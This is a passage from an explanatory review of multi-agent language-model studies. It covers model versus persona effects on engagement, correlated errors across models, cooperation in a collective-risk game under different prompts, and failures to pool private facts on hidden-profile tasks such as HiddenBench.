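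In a run with ten Qwen agents and ten gpt-oss agents, the expected share of comments from Qwen to gpt-oss is 10/20 × 10/19, or 26.3%. If the agents write 1,000 comments and 342 of them go from Qwen to gpt-oss, the observed share is 34.2% and *H* is 0.342 / 0.263 − 1, or about +0.30. This means Qwen agents commented on gpt-oss agents 30% more than random mixing predicts. *H* can also rise because a model comments more often overall. If the Qwen agents wrote 60% of all comments and picked their targets at random, their *H* would be +0.20 towards both models, so it is safest to compare one model's *H* values across different targets.

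On that comparison, gpt-oss had an incoming *H* of +0.39 in the two- and three-model runs, averaged over the commenting models, and its agents received the most comments per agent in 94% of the runs that included it. Magistral's incoming *H* was negative from every model, including itself. The rotation allows a more direct comparison. With the other assignments in the same seed held fixed, a persona averaged 11.5 comments per post when it ran on gpt-oss and 8.9 when it ran on Magistral.

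### How much the model and the persona explain

Roytburg and Ippolito then calculated what percentage of the variation in comments per post each factor explains. At 0%, knowing an agent's model would not help predict its comments per post, and at 100% it would predict them exactly. The "new data" columns come from a stricter test, which first removes differences between runs, then fits the prediction on four fifths of the data and checks it on the rest.

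| Models in the run | Base model | Persona | Base model, new data | Persona, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.2% | 8.6% | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 3 | 15.6% | 7.0% | 14.9% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 31.7% | 5.6% | 31.6% | −7.0% |

A negative figure means the prediction did worse than guessing the average. The stricter test matters because there were 43 personas and at most five models, and a factor with more categories can fit more of the noise. On new data, knowing the model and knowing the persona help prediction about equally in the two-model runs, but knowing the model helps much more in the others.

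The paper interprets the rising figures as a sign that the base model matters more as more models join the network, but they may rise because a larger share of the runs with more models included both the most and the least popular model. All 24 four-model runs used gpt-oss, Magistral, Qwen and GLM-4, so each contained both. If the other runs were spread evenly over the possible combinations, as the run counts suggest, only 10 of the 100 two-model runs and 27 of the 90 three-model runs did. In the four-model runs, which model an agent ran on accounted for 31.7% of the variation, and whether it ran on gpt-oss alone accounted for 28.8%.

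Whether an agent's own model explains more of the variation than its persona also depends on which models take part. Without the runs that included gpt-oss, the model explained 9.3% of the variation in three-model runs and the persona 9.8%. Without those that included GLM-4, the model explained 2.3% in two-model runs and the persona 13.3%. Magistral's last place also depends on the other models, since Gemma finished last in 30 of 39 additional four-model runs that included it.

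The platform's rules also affected the results. In the main runs, a model's agents temporarily could not post after writing more than their fair share of posts. Without this rule, GLM-4's agents wrote 74–83% of all posts, and in the three-model test incoming *H* for gpt-oss fell from +0.27 to −0.52. The feed was also partly random, so agents did not all see the same posts. When all agents saw the same ranking, Qwen's extra attention to gpt-oss disappeared. The experiment shows that gpt-oss's posts attracted more comments under one set of rules, and a real platform might have different ones.

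Agents had only the text of the posts to go on, and it does seem to explain the model's effect. A simple classifier using word patterns correctly identified which of the five models had written a text 92% of the time. Once the researchers accounted for length and style, knowing the model added almost nothing to their predictions of how many comments a post received. The posts of gpt-oss were longer and full of phrases like "audit trail", and adjusting for length alone removed about half of its advantage. Personas also affected the text, since a similar classifier picked the right one out of 43 in 33% of cases, against 2.3% by chance, but they had less influence than the model on the number of comments.

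These results come only from models with 20 to 32 billion parameters, which are much weaker than the leading commercial systems. The measured outcome is engagement, and a model can attract comments without reasoning well or changing anyone's mind. The four-model runs, which gave the most striking figures, used only two random seeds with 12 assignments each. A seed fixes which personas take part and how they are grouped, so these 24 runs provide far less independent evidence than 24 runs with different seeds would.

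### Outcomes and jobs that change the answer

Whether model or persona has the larger effect depends on the outcome and on how much the models and personas being compared differ. A persona can strongly influence political stance. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), an assigned ideological persona accounted for 24.9% of the variation in stance within a single model, DeepSeek-V3.1. In *When Do LLM Personas Support Visualization Design?* (2026), agents chose colours for words. Persona explained more of the variation than model for every abstract concept, but its average share was only 3.8%, and the three models were all small versions of GPT. Models from one company may differ less than models from several, which would make persona more likely to have the larger share.

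A role can also be a job with its own inputs and powers. *EO-Agents* (2026) tests all eight ways of assigning either GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 to each of three jobs, which are filtering, generating and judging research ideas. This design can show that the choice of model matters in one job and hardly at all in another.

Pavlíček and colleagues found this pattern in fact-checking. Two agents proposed quotations for or against a claim, and a third, the auditor, judged each quotation without knowing which side it was meant to support. A fixed program turned the auditor's findings into a verdict. Every agent saw the same prepared evidence on 300 claims and could not search for more, so changing a model could affect judgement but not the information available. The outcome depended mainly on the auditor's model and barely on the models that proposed quotations, so a team of three different models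 could behave much like its auditor.

### Seven models in one discussion

*Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (El Kandoussi, 2026) tested whether models behave differently from one another when the researcher assigns them no persona or job. Seven models discussed a fictional project, in most cases a food delivery app with a budget of €50,000. The prompt gave each agent only a neutral label, such as Agent-A, and a list of the other agents. Across 208 runs in 12 conditions, two language-model judges checked 13,786 messages for five behaviours: sending a brief message without content, commenting on the conversation, assigning a task to someone, naming specific technologies and agreeing with someone by name.

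The rates of the five behaviours make up an agent's profile. El Kandoussi compared profiles by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two agents show the behaviours in the same proportions and 0 when they have none in common. The measure ignores how often the behaviours occur overall, so an agent that assigns tasks in 40% of its messages and names technologies in 20% has a similarity of 1 with an agent whose rates are 20% and 10%.

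| Condition | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Different models, neutral labels | 0.56 |
| Different models, real model names shown | 0.77 |
| Eight copies of Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 |
| Different models, empty prompt | 0.89 |

Different models behaved less alike than copies of one model. When the agents saw names such as "GPT-OSS 120B" instead of neutral labels, much of the difference disappeared. All of them mentioned technologies more often, and they assigned tasks and expressed agreement less. A model name reveals the company, the family and sometimes the size, and the experiment can't show which of these had the effect. *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses a crossed design to study a related question. It runs three single-model teams and one mixed team, each with names visible and with names hidden, to measure any effect of the names while holding the team fixed.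 Neutral labels are the safer choice unless a study is about the names themselves.

The gap between 0.56 and 0.85 may not be due only to mixing models. The mixed groups also contained an eighth agent that had stopped working and posted an error notice on each of its turns, while the same-model groups had no such agent. El Kandoussi analysed direct reactions to the broken agent separately, but its notices could also have affected who took the lead. In addition, the same-model groups all used one model, so eight copies of another might have scored differently.

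El Kandoussi also ran each agent alone and found the five behaviours in 4.2% of messages, compared with 64.3% in the mixed groups. He concludes that the differences emerge from interaction. Part of that difference in rates follows from the definitions, since an agent with no partners can't assign one a task or agree with one by name. The empty-prompt result is more informative. When the prompt no longer told the same models who they were or who else was present, they became about as similar as copies of one model, so the models alone did not produce the varied behaviour.

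### Why models from different companies share mistakes

People often mix models in a group to get independent opinions. But if two models tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong, using data from two public leaderboards. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42.3% and 12.7%. Pairs from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, but models that shared neither still tended to make the same errors. A Google model and a Writer model, with no publicly stated connection, chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of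 the questions they both got wrong.

More accurate models also had more similar errors. This may be because accurate models mostly fail on questions with a tempting wrong answer or an incorrect answer key. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher rate on legal questions, where models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of its 15 models chose the right answer, but a majority vote got only 84.3% right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

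Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts such overlap into a number of independent votes:

*n*_eff = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ)

Here *k* is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if one model's mistakes don't help predict another's and 1 if the models always fail together. Nine models from seven families had an average φ of 0.391 when they judged whether one sentence follows from another. That gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. Ninety models with the same correlation would amount to only 2.5. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. A model was counted as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of 100 people, and the items were ones that people often dispute, so some of the shared errors may be a shared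 way of reading the sentences. Kohli found that the difficulty of the items, measured by how much people disagreed, explained little of the panel's shortfall.

Different models also make similar errors when forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on different questions, so the comparison is rough.

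The evidence on open-ended writing is more disputed. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) examined more than 70 models and found that different ones often gave strikingly similar answers to prompts with no single right answer. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that the original comparison was too easy because it set answers to one prompt against answers to unrelated prompts, which naturally have little in common. They found that 20–32% of same-prompt pairs passed the original paper's threshold for high similarity even when the two answers expressed different ideas. Same-prompt answers in the original data still passed it two to three times as often, so the critique reduces the effect without removing it. When the critics asked 15 models from three companies for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a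 river. Neither paper collected answers from people, so it is unclear whether the models are more alike than human writers would be.

*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* argues that agents with fundamentally different architectures would be far less likely to fail together. That may be true of designs that depart from the transformer, but mixing today's popular models doesn't test it, because most current language models are transformers. Pavlíček and colleagues made a smaller change by taking their auditor from another model family. Its verdicts became neither more reliable nor more independent of the single model they were meant to check.

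Shared errors also affect how to read the grid of models and facts. If two models are each wrong on 30% of questions and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 9%. With the average correlation that Kohli measured, both are wrong on about 17%. Some of their agreement therefore exists before they communicate, and a researcher can measure it by having each agent answer alone first.

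## Whether cooperation responds to stakes and partners

An agent that always contributes its share and one that does so only when it is worthwhile behave identically as long as contributing is worthwhile. To tell them apart, a researcher has to change the stakes or the partners and see whether the agent's choices change. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) did this with five models in 3,950 games in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*.

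### The collective-risk game

Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player privately puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool, and then everyone sees the contributions. If the pool reaches 120 by the end, all players keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, a single lottery decides whether everyone loses their remaining units, which happens with probability *p*. Players don't get their contributions back in either case. The game comes from a 2008 experiment in which people faced a simulated climate disaster.

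If player *i* pays *x*ᵢ in total and the pool ends at *X*, the player's expected payoff is:

- 40 − *x*ᵢ if *X* ≥ 120
- (1 − *p*) × (40 − *x*ᵢ) if *X* < 120

If nobody contributes, each player's expected payoff is (1 − *p*) × 40, which is 36 units at *p* = 0.1 and 4 at *p* = 0.9. If everyone contributes 2 units per round, each contributes 20 in total, the pool reaches exactly 120, and each keeps 20 for certain. The two plans are equally good when (1 − *p*) × 40 = 20, or *p* = 1/2. No other total does better for the group, because contributions above 120 are wasted, as are all contributions to a pool that falls short. The group therefore gets the highest average payoff by contributing nothing when *p* is below 1/2 and exactly 120 when *p* is above 1/2.

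When a player chooses between paying nothing and paying the fair share of 20, the better choice depends on the partners only above the turning point. Below it, paying nothing leaves the player with an expected payoff above 20 whatever the others do, while paying the fair share leaves at most 20. A smaller payment can still be worthwhile below the turning point. At *p* = 0.4, if the others pay 110 in total, a player who adds the missing 10 keeps 30, while one who pays nothing can expect only 24. At *p* = 0.9, paying the fair share is a best response if the other five do the same, since it secures 20 units instead of an expected 4. If the other five pay nothing, one player's 40 units can't reach the target, so any payment is a loss.

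A payment can't help anyone when *p* = 0, because there is no catastrophe to prevent. The same is true once the pool has reached 120 or can no longer get there, because the outcome is settled. Neither caution nor concern for the group would explain a payment in these situations.

### Contributions at different levels of risk

Huynh and colleagues took one model from each of five companies, choosing the kind that a business might deploy in large numbers. They first had six copies of the same model play together, ten times at each of 11 risk levels. In each round, every copy received the rules and the full record of contributions, but not the pool's running total. In the prompt, the researchers called the pool a "climate account" and wrote that the group "must" reach the target, but they never told the player what to aim for.

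The table shows how much each player paid on average over the ten rounds. The last column covers all 11 risk levels.

| Model | *p* = 0 | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.9 | Games reaching 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 0 or 20 | 20 | |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.1 | 21.2 | 98% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.9 | 19.8 | 70% |
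| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 33.6 | 38.2 | 100% |

Four of the models paid about 20 at every positive risk level, on both sides of the turning point, but human groups in the 2008 experiment responded to the risk. Half of the human groups reached the target at *p* = 0.9, and none did at *p* = 0.1.

The success rates don't measure how much money the groups wasted. Gemini and Grok both reached the target every time, but Gemini's players kept 20 units each and Grok's could expect to keep only 5. Grok's groups usually reached 120 around round 7, and each player then put in another 13 units after the target had been met. Qwen's players usually paid 2 for nine rounds and nothing in the last, which left the pool at 108. Skipping the last payment saved each player 2 units but left it with an expected payoff of 2.2 at *p* = 0.9. If everyone had paid 2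 more, each player would have kept 20. Each player's expected payoff would have been higher even if nobody had paid anything.

Either habit or caution could explain why a model contributes the same amount at every risk level above zero, because a very cautious player might prefer a certain 20 to a 90% chance of 40. Economists often describe caution with a number γ, where a payoff *w* has the value *w*^(1−γ) / (1−γ). At γ = 0 only the average payoff matters, and higher values mean more caution. When the risk *p* is 0.1, a player prefers the certain 20 if 20^(1−γ) ≥ 0.9 × 40^(1−γ), which is true when γ is at least 0.85. If γ is 1 or higher, the player prefers the certain 20 at any positive risk.

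At *p* = 0, paying means keeping 20 for certain instead of 40 for certain, so caution can't explain a payment. Four of the five models still paid about as much as they did at other risk levels. Only GPT-5.6 Luna paid nothing at zero risk. It paid about 20 at every other level, so its payment depended on whether there was any risk, not on how high the risk was.

### Changing the prompt

The original prompt contained two hints at an equal split: an average of 2 per player per round, and an example of a player who pays 2 each time. Removing both didn't noticeably lower any model's contributions. Qwen's rose from 18.4 to 34.8, so its groups now reached the target every time. But they overpaid so much that each player's expected payoff fell from 10.8 to 5.2.

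Next, the researchers kept the hints and replaced words such as "must", "target" and "disaster" with neutral ones. In a further version, they kept the neutral wording and told the player in an opening paragraph that this was a paid economics experiment, that only its own final cash payoff mattered to it, and that there were no right or wrong answers.

| Prompt and risk | Claude | Gemini | Luna | Qwen | Grok |
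|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, *p* = 0 | 20.9 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 18.0 | 37.4 |
| Neutral, *p* = 0 | 18.0 | 19.9 | 0.4 | 18.1 | 39.8 |
| Neutral with goal, *p* = 0 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 36.7 |
| Neutral with goal, *p* = 0.1 | 19.8 | 20.2 | 7.7 | 6.4 | 36.7 |
| Neutral with goal, *p* = 0.9 | 20.2 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 10.1 | 38.7 |

Neutral wording alone had little effect at zero risk, but stating the goal nearly eliminated Claude's and Gemini's payments and greatly reduced Qwen's. Even with the goal stated, most models did not adjust their payments to the size of the risk. Claude and Gemini went from paying almost nothing at *p* = 0 to paying the full fair share at *p* = 0.1, as a very cautious player would. Only Luna paid little at low risk and the fair share at high risk.

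### Correct answers and unchanged play

The models' contributions might have stayed flat because they couldn't work out which plan paid more. To check this, Huynh and colleagues repeated the original game and questioned one player in separate calls, so the answers never entered the game. One question was whether a player earns more on average by paying 2 every round and reaching the target or by paying nothing and missing it.

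Claude answered correctly every time, Gemini 99% of the time and Luna 84%. In the first half of the games at *p* = 0.1, these three models said paying nothing was better in 97% of their answers, but they paid an average of 20.1 units in those games, and 20.3 at *p* = 0.9. Qwen answered that paying nothing was better at every risk level, including 0.9, and still paid 18 units.

The mismatch is weaker evidence of a habit than the payments at zero risk, because the question asked about averages and a cautious player might not want the highest average. It does show that a model's answers about a game are a poor substitute for watching it play. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) found a similar gap in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They estimated models' preferences from 15 standard tests, but the estimates didn't consistently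 predict behaviour in three social dilemmas, including a collective-risk game. Estimates fitted to play in one dilemma did help predict play in the others, so the models' behaviour had some regularity that the tests didn't measure.

### Scripted partners

In self-play, the partners change whenever the model does. Huynh and colleagues therefore paired one model with five scripted players that followed a fixed rule, without telling the model they were scripted. They found the best response to each rule by trying all 59,049 possible sequences of ten moves.

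The best response is to pay nothing when the partners always pay 0, because the target is out of reach, and when they always pay 4, because they reach it on their own. When they always pay 2, the best response is to pay nothing below the turning point and 20 above it. The table gives the average total that each model paid and how much of that total it paid after the outcome was settled.

| Model | Partners pay 0 | of which after settled | Partners pay 2 | Partners pay 4 | of which after settled |
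|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 7.8 | 0.1 | 21.1 | 15.3 | 1.1 |
| Gemini | 13.9 | 0.2 | 20.0 | 10.9 | 0.0 |
| Luna | 8.5 | 0.0 | 20.0 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen | 29.9 | 12.1 | 18.1 | 20.4 | 8.1 |
| Grok | 30.7 | 11.1 | 29.9 | 32.9 | 16.2 |

The models contributed something in every one of the 1,000 scripted games, including those with partners who copied the group's average. They played exactly optimally in 186 games. In all 186 the model contributed 20, so the models were optimal only when their usual contribution happened to be the right one.

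Even so, the four models other than Grok adapted to their partners, though they responded little to the risk level. The paper's title goes too far if it suggests otherwise about partners. Luna paid 20 with partners who paid their share, but less than half of that with partners who paid nothing or the maximum. For these four models, partner type explained 69–92% of the variation in payments across the three fixed rules, while the risk level explained at most 5%, even counting its interaction with partner type. For a player who always chose the best response in the same games, risk would explain half of the variation.

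Grok's payments depended mostly on its own first move. It opened with 4 in about half its games, before it had any information about its partners, and then tended to repeat its opening payment.

Paying early may be a reasonable way to find out how an unknown partner plays. That reason doesn't apply to payments made after the outcome is settled, and only Qwen and Grok made many of those. They may have lost track of the pool's total, which the prompt didn't show, although it was possible to work out. In self-play, Claude's players paid nothing in the last round 89% of the time when the pool had already reached 120, and 12% of the time when it hadn't.

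### Mixed groups

Qwen's tendency to skip the last payment also caused other models' groups to fail. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but when one Qwen agent replaced a Gemini agent, only 11 of 30 games succeeded. Before the last round, the pool typically stood at 108 and needed 2 more units from each agent. Qwen paid nothing in 92% of such cases. Groups of five Claude or five Grok agents with one Qwen agent succeeded in all 30 games, because Claude and Grok tend to pay more than their share, which left their groups with units to spare.

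Qwen played in 323 of the mixed games that failed. If it had paid 2 in the last round whenever it actually paid nothing, and all other moves had stayed the same, 298 of those games would have reached the target. This is only a recalculation, but it helps that the other agents had no later round in which to change their moves in response.

Generous partners had the opposite effect. In groups with five Grok agents, a single Luna agent contributed 10.5 units, a single Gemini agent 14.6 and a single Claude agent 16.1. Claude and Gemini mostly contributed as usual until the pool reached 120 and then stopped, while Luna contributed less from early on.

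### Which model spreads when agents copy high earners

If operators replace low-earning agents with copies of high-earning ones, the mix of models will change over time. Huynh and colleagues used the payoffs from their games to calculate this change. In each step, one agent compares its expected payoff with another's and copies the other's model with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ is how much more the other earns. It copies an equal earner half the time and an agent that earns 2 units more 88% of the time. Occasionally a new model enters and either takes over or dies out before the next one arrives.

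The result depends on how many agents are compared. Within one game, an agent that contributes less always earns more, because all the agents face the same pool and the same lottery. At *p* = 0.9, one Qwen agent playing with five Gemini agents earns 9.5 on average, while its partners earn 9.2. In a population of six, these are the only agents, so Qwen has the advantage even though it causes most of the failures.

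In a population of 30 that forms random groups of six, each Gemini agent shares a group with the lone Qwen agent 5 times in 29. It earns 9.2 in those groups and 20 in the others, so its average is (24/29) × 20 + (5/29) × 9.2, or about 18.1. The Qwen agent is present at every failure it causes, so it still averages 9.5.

In the population of six, Qwen had the largest long-run share at all three risk levels, from 89% at *p* = 0.1 to 47% at *p* = 0.9. At *p* = 0.9, groups selected in this way reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for a model picked at random. In the population of 30, Gemini took over almost completely at *p* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, but Qwen still won at *p* = 0.1, where missing the target has little consequence.

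These winners depend on which models take part and on the original prompt. Without Gemini, Luna wins the larger population at moderate and high risk. Depending on the prompt, 41% to 100% of Qwen players skipped the last payment. Huynh and colleagues report that copying high earners made larger groups more selfish in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). That finding is compatible with Huynh and colleagues' own result, because they enlarged the population but kept each group at six.

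### Why other experiments find defection

These results seem to conflict with *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which current models almost always defected in one-shot social dilemmas. The experiments differ in several ways.

| | Collective-risk game, original prompt | Collective-risk game, goal stated | One-shot dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's stated goal | None | Own cash payoff | Own points |
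| Can paying be in a player's own interest? | Yes, at high risk | Yes, at high risk | No, if all players are rational |
| Reasoning before the move | Prompt asks only for the decision | Prompt asks only for the decision | Yes, except in one Gemini setting |

At high risk there is no real conflict, because a selfish player should pay 20 if it expects the others to do so. The fair comparison is with the game at *p* = 0, where paying is a dominated action, like cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, adding the goal of looking after its own payoff to the neutral prompt cut Claude's contribution by 98%, Gemini's by 93% and Qwen's by 73%. Most of the apparent conflict for these three models therefore comes from whether the prompt includes that goal.

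The selfish goal doesn't fully explain how the models played. Grok's contribution fell by only 8%, and Tewolde and colleagues found that the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of their games despite the instruction to maximise its own points. Defection doesn't seem to require reasoning before the move, since Gemini 3 Flash also defected without it. The two studies used different models, and Tewolde and colleagues gave all of theirs the selfish goal, so their results can't show how those models would have played without it.

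### Habit or an attempt to follow the prompt

Huynh and colleagues call a nearly flat contribution a default, using the word only for the behaviour, not for any reasoning behind it. Abels and colleagues list other possible reasons for cooperation, such as concern for another player, the expectation of a returned favour, or a wrong idea of how the partner will act. None of these explains the payments at zero risk, which benefit nobody and are a loss whatever the partners do.

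More plausibly, the models may have interpreted the prompt as a request to meet the group target in equal shares. Developers train assistants to follow instructions, and the prompt set a target and gave an example of paying 2 per round. This would explain why Claude and Gemini paid at zero risk under this prompt but not when it stated a different goal, and why they stopped once the target was reached or out of reach. It fits Qwen and Grok less well, because they often kept paying after the outcome was settled.

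The changes in wording don't rule this out. The neutral prompt dropped "must" and "target" but kept the hints at an equal split. The prompt without hints kept "must" and "target", and the researchers didn't try it at zero risk. No version removed both cues, so a model could always find some sign of what the writer wanted. Huynh and colleagues also suggest that developers' later training encourages models to pay their share unless a prompt tells them otherwise, and that an equal split may be obvious enough for models to work out from the target alone.

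The stated goal has a similar problem because it was both explicit and selfish. Telling the agents to maximise the group's total cash would help separate the effects of these two properties. At *p* = 0, the group's total is also highest when nobody pays, so a model that stopped paying because the goal was explicit should stop under this goal too, whereas one that stopped because the goal was selfish might start paying again.

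## Groups whose members hold different facts

In the collective-risk game, every player saw the same rules and the same record of contributions, but members of a working group often know different things. One agent may read a network's logs while another watches its hardware sensors. Such a group can fail even when every member reasons well, if nobody mentions the fact that would settle the question.

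### The hidden-profile design

Suppose four panellists must choose between two job candidates, Anna and Ben, and the better candidate is the one with more good references. Anna has three, and all four panellists have read them. Ben has four, but each panellist has read only one of them, and no two have read the same one. Each panellist therefore knows of three good references for Anna and one for Ben. If they voted without discussion, they would all choose Anna, even though Ben is the better candidate.

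In a hidden profile task, the facts everyone shares favour a wrong option, and the group can identify the right one only by pooling its members' private facts. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) gives language-model agents a hidden profile task about hiring. It also asks each agent for a private recommendation, which can reveal an agent that publicly agrees with the panel without having changed its mind.

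Stasser and Titus introduced the design in 1985 to study human groups. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) describes two habits that later research found in such groups. People mention facts everyone knows more often than facts only they know, and they tend to share facts that support the option they already prefer. For example, a panellist who favours Anna has little reason to mention a reference that supports Ben.

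Researchers can run the same task in two ways, which is the design's main strength. They can give every member all the facts (the full-profile condition) or divide the facts among the members (the hidden-profile condition). If members choose correctly with all the facts but the group chooses wrongly when the facts are divided, the task wasn't too hard for them, and the error came from how they exchanged what they knew.

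### The evacuation task

Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built a set of hidden-profile tasks called HiddenBench. In one of them, four leaders of a village must choose where to evacuate after heavy rain. They share seven facts:

- A bridge leads to West City, where the hotels are ready with supplies.
- A tunnel leads to East Town, which offers shelter and volunteers.
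- A driveway and walking trails lead to North Hill. Its school is usable but lacks privacy, and a mudslide blocks the trails.

On these facts, North Hill looks like the worst choice. Each leader also has one private fact, and the table adds these one at a time.

| Private fact added | West City | East Town | North Hill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Looks good | Looks good | Looks worst |
| The river is just below the bridge | Bridge still passable | Looks good | Looks worst |
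| A dam upstream will release water in a minute | Ruled out, as the bridge will flood | Looks good | Looks worst |
| A supply truck was heading to the tunnel | Ruled out | Looks even better | Looks worst |
| A massive fire blocks the supply truck | Ruled out | Ruled out, as the way through is blocked | Only option left, by the driveway |

Leaders need to combine the private facts in pairs to make use of them. A leader who knows only about the dam can't tell whether the water will reach the bridge, and one who knows only about the fire can't tell which road it blocks. A group that pools the first three facts will probably choose East Town, which is still wrong. Voting doesn't help either, because no single private fact would make a leader prefer North Hill.

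The agents don't know which of their facts are private. The prompt lists all eight in random order and gives no hint that the other agents have received different ones. It also calls for messages of one or two sentences, so an agent has to choose which facts to mention without knowing which ones the others lack.

### Results on HiddenBench

HiddenBench contains 65 tasks. Li and colleagues wrote three and adapted five from experiments with people. GPT-4.1 generated the other 57, so their answers are less likely to be in a model's training data. That data may already include the answers to classic tasks such as Student Body President, which *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) uses to test teams of language models.

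GPT-4.1 wrote 200 candidate tasks. GPT-4.1 agents then answered each one without discussion, in ten sessions where every agent had all the facts and ten where the facts were divided among them. Li and colleagues kept only the 57 tasks that the agents got right at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with the facts divided.

Li and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. Groups with divided facts averaged 30.1% accuracy after discussion, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. Its agents' accuracy rose from 21.7% before discussion to 67.1% after it, compared with 98.1% when they had all the facts. Discussion didn't help GPT-5 Nano. These models date from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about the newest systems.

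To compare models with people, Li and colleagues recruited 96 participants in groups of four. The groups worked on the three handwritten tasks, with 15 minutes to chat. Each participant earned a dollar for a correct answer and another if the whole group was correct. The last column shows how much the discussion narrowed the gap between the first and third figures.

| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all facts | Gap closed |
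|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% | 54% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% | 31% |

GPT-4.1 was better than people at drawing the right conclusion from all the facts, but worse at getting the facts to the members who needed them. The comparison covers only one model and three tasks, so it can't show that people pool information better than language models in general.

The filter raises a separate problem because GPT-4.1 both wrote the generated tasks and decided which ones to keep. GPT-4.1 can solve every generated task when given all the facts, but other models may read the same story differently. One model scored only 43.5% with all the facts, so many of its groups' failures may not be caused by poor communication. A model less easily drawn to the wrong options that fooled GPT-4.1 has an advantage before the discussion starts.

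The filter probably didn't create the overall gap between groups and single agents. It didn't use results from after the discussion, and GPT-4.1 shows the same gap on the handwritten tasks, which weren't filtered. The ranking of the models is less certain, and filtering the candidates again with a model from another company would show whether it holds.

### Why groups miss the private facts

Li and colleagues tested several prompt changes with GPT-4.1 on the handwritten tasks, where ordinary groups scored 23.3%. Asking the agents to be cooperative made little difference. Telling them that others might hold different information raised accuracy to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. Both are well below the 73.3% that GPT-4.1 scored with all the facts.

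Prompting one of the four agents to dissent raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups to 49.2% but lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash groups from 88.9% to 30.6%. A result about dissent in one model's groups therefore may not hold for another's.

Larger groups gained less from discussion. With GPT-4.1, discussion added 35 percentage points in groups of three, 25 in groups of four and less than one in groups of seven. But groups of six gained more than groups of five, and each size above four had only five tasks. Larger groups also faced a harder problem, because each extra agent brought another fact that the group needed. If each agent has an 80% chance of mentioning its private fact, a group of three will hear all the facts 51% of the time, but a group of seven only 21% of the time.

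To find out whether agents fail to share facts or fail to use them, Li and colleagues ran 18 of the tasks with several changes to the discussion:

- In forced disclosure, each agent's first message included everything it knew.
- In the secretary condition, an additional agent summarised the disclosed facts after each round.
- In the structured protocol, each agent spent two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts and giving one reason why the leading option might be wrong. It then summarised the best evidence and the remaining uncertainty before voting.

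| | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% | 4.3% |
| Secretary | 24.1% | 71.3% | |
| Structured protocol | 80.0% | 72.7% | 74.3% |
| Forced disclosure | 92.6% | 98.2% | |
| Ordinary discussion, all 65 tasks | about 34% | 55.0% | 39.4% |

Li and colleagues tested two models with all the facts shared, and both nearly always found the answer. This suggests that the main difficulty on these tasks is getting private facts into the discussion. The structured protocol overcame much of this difficulty without telling the agents that their information differed.

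Judging by the last row, these gains seem exaggerated. All three models did far worse in ordinary discussion on the 18 tasks than on the full benchmark, so either these tasks were unusually hard or the discussions ran differently. Compared with ordinary discussion on the full benchmark, the protocol's advantage would be about 46 points instead of 76 for GPT-4.1, and about 18 instead of 55 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

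*Silo-Bench* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its 1,620 experiments, agents exchanged information actively but consistently failed to combine what they had gathered. Both conclusions can be right, because communication can fail at more than one point. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) separates three requirements: the message format must be able to carry the necessary information, the sender must choose the right facts, and the receiver must use them correctly.

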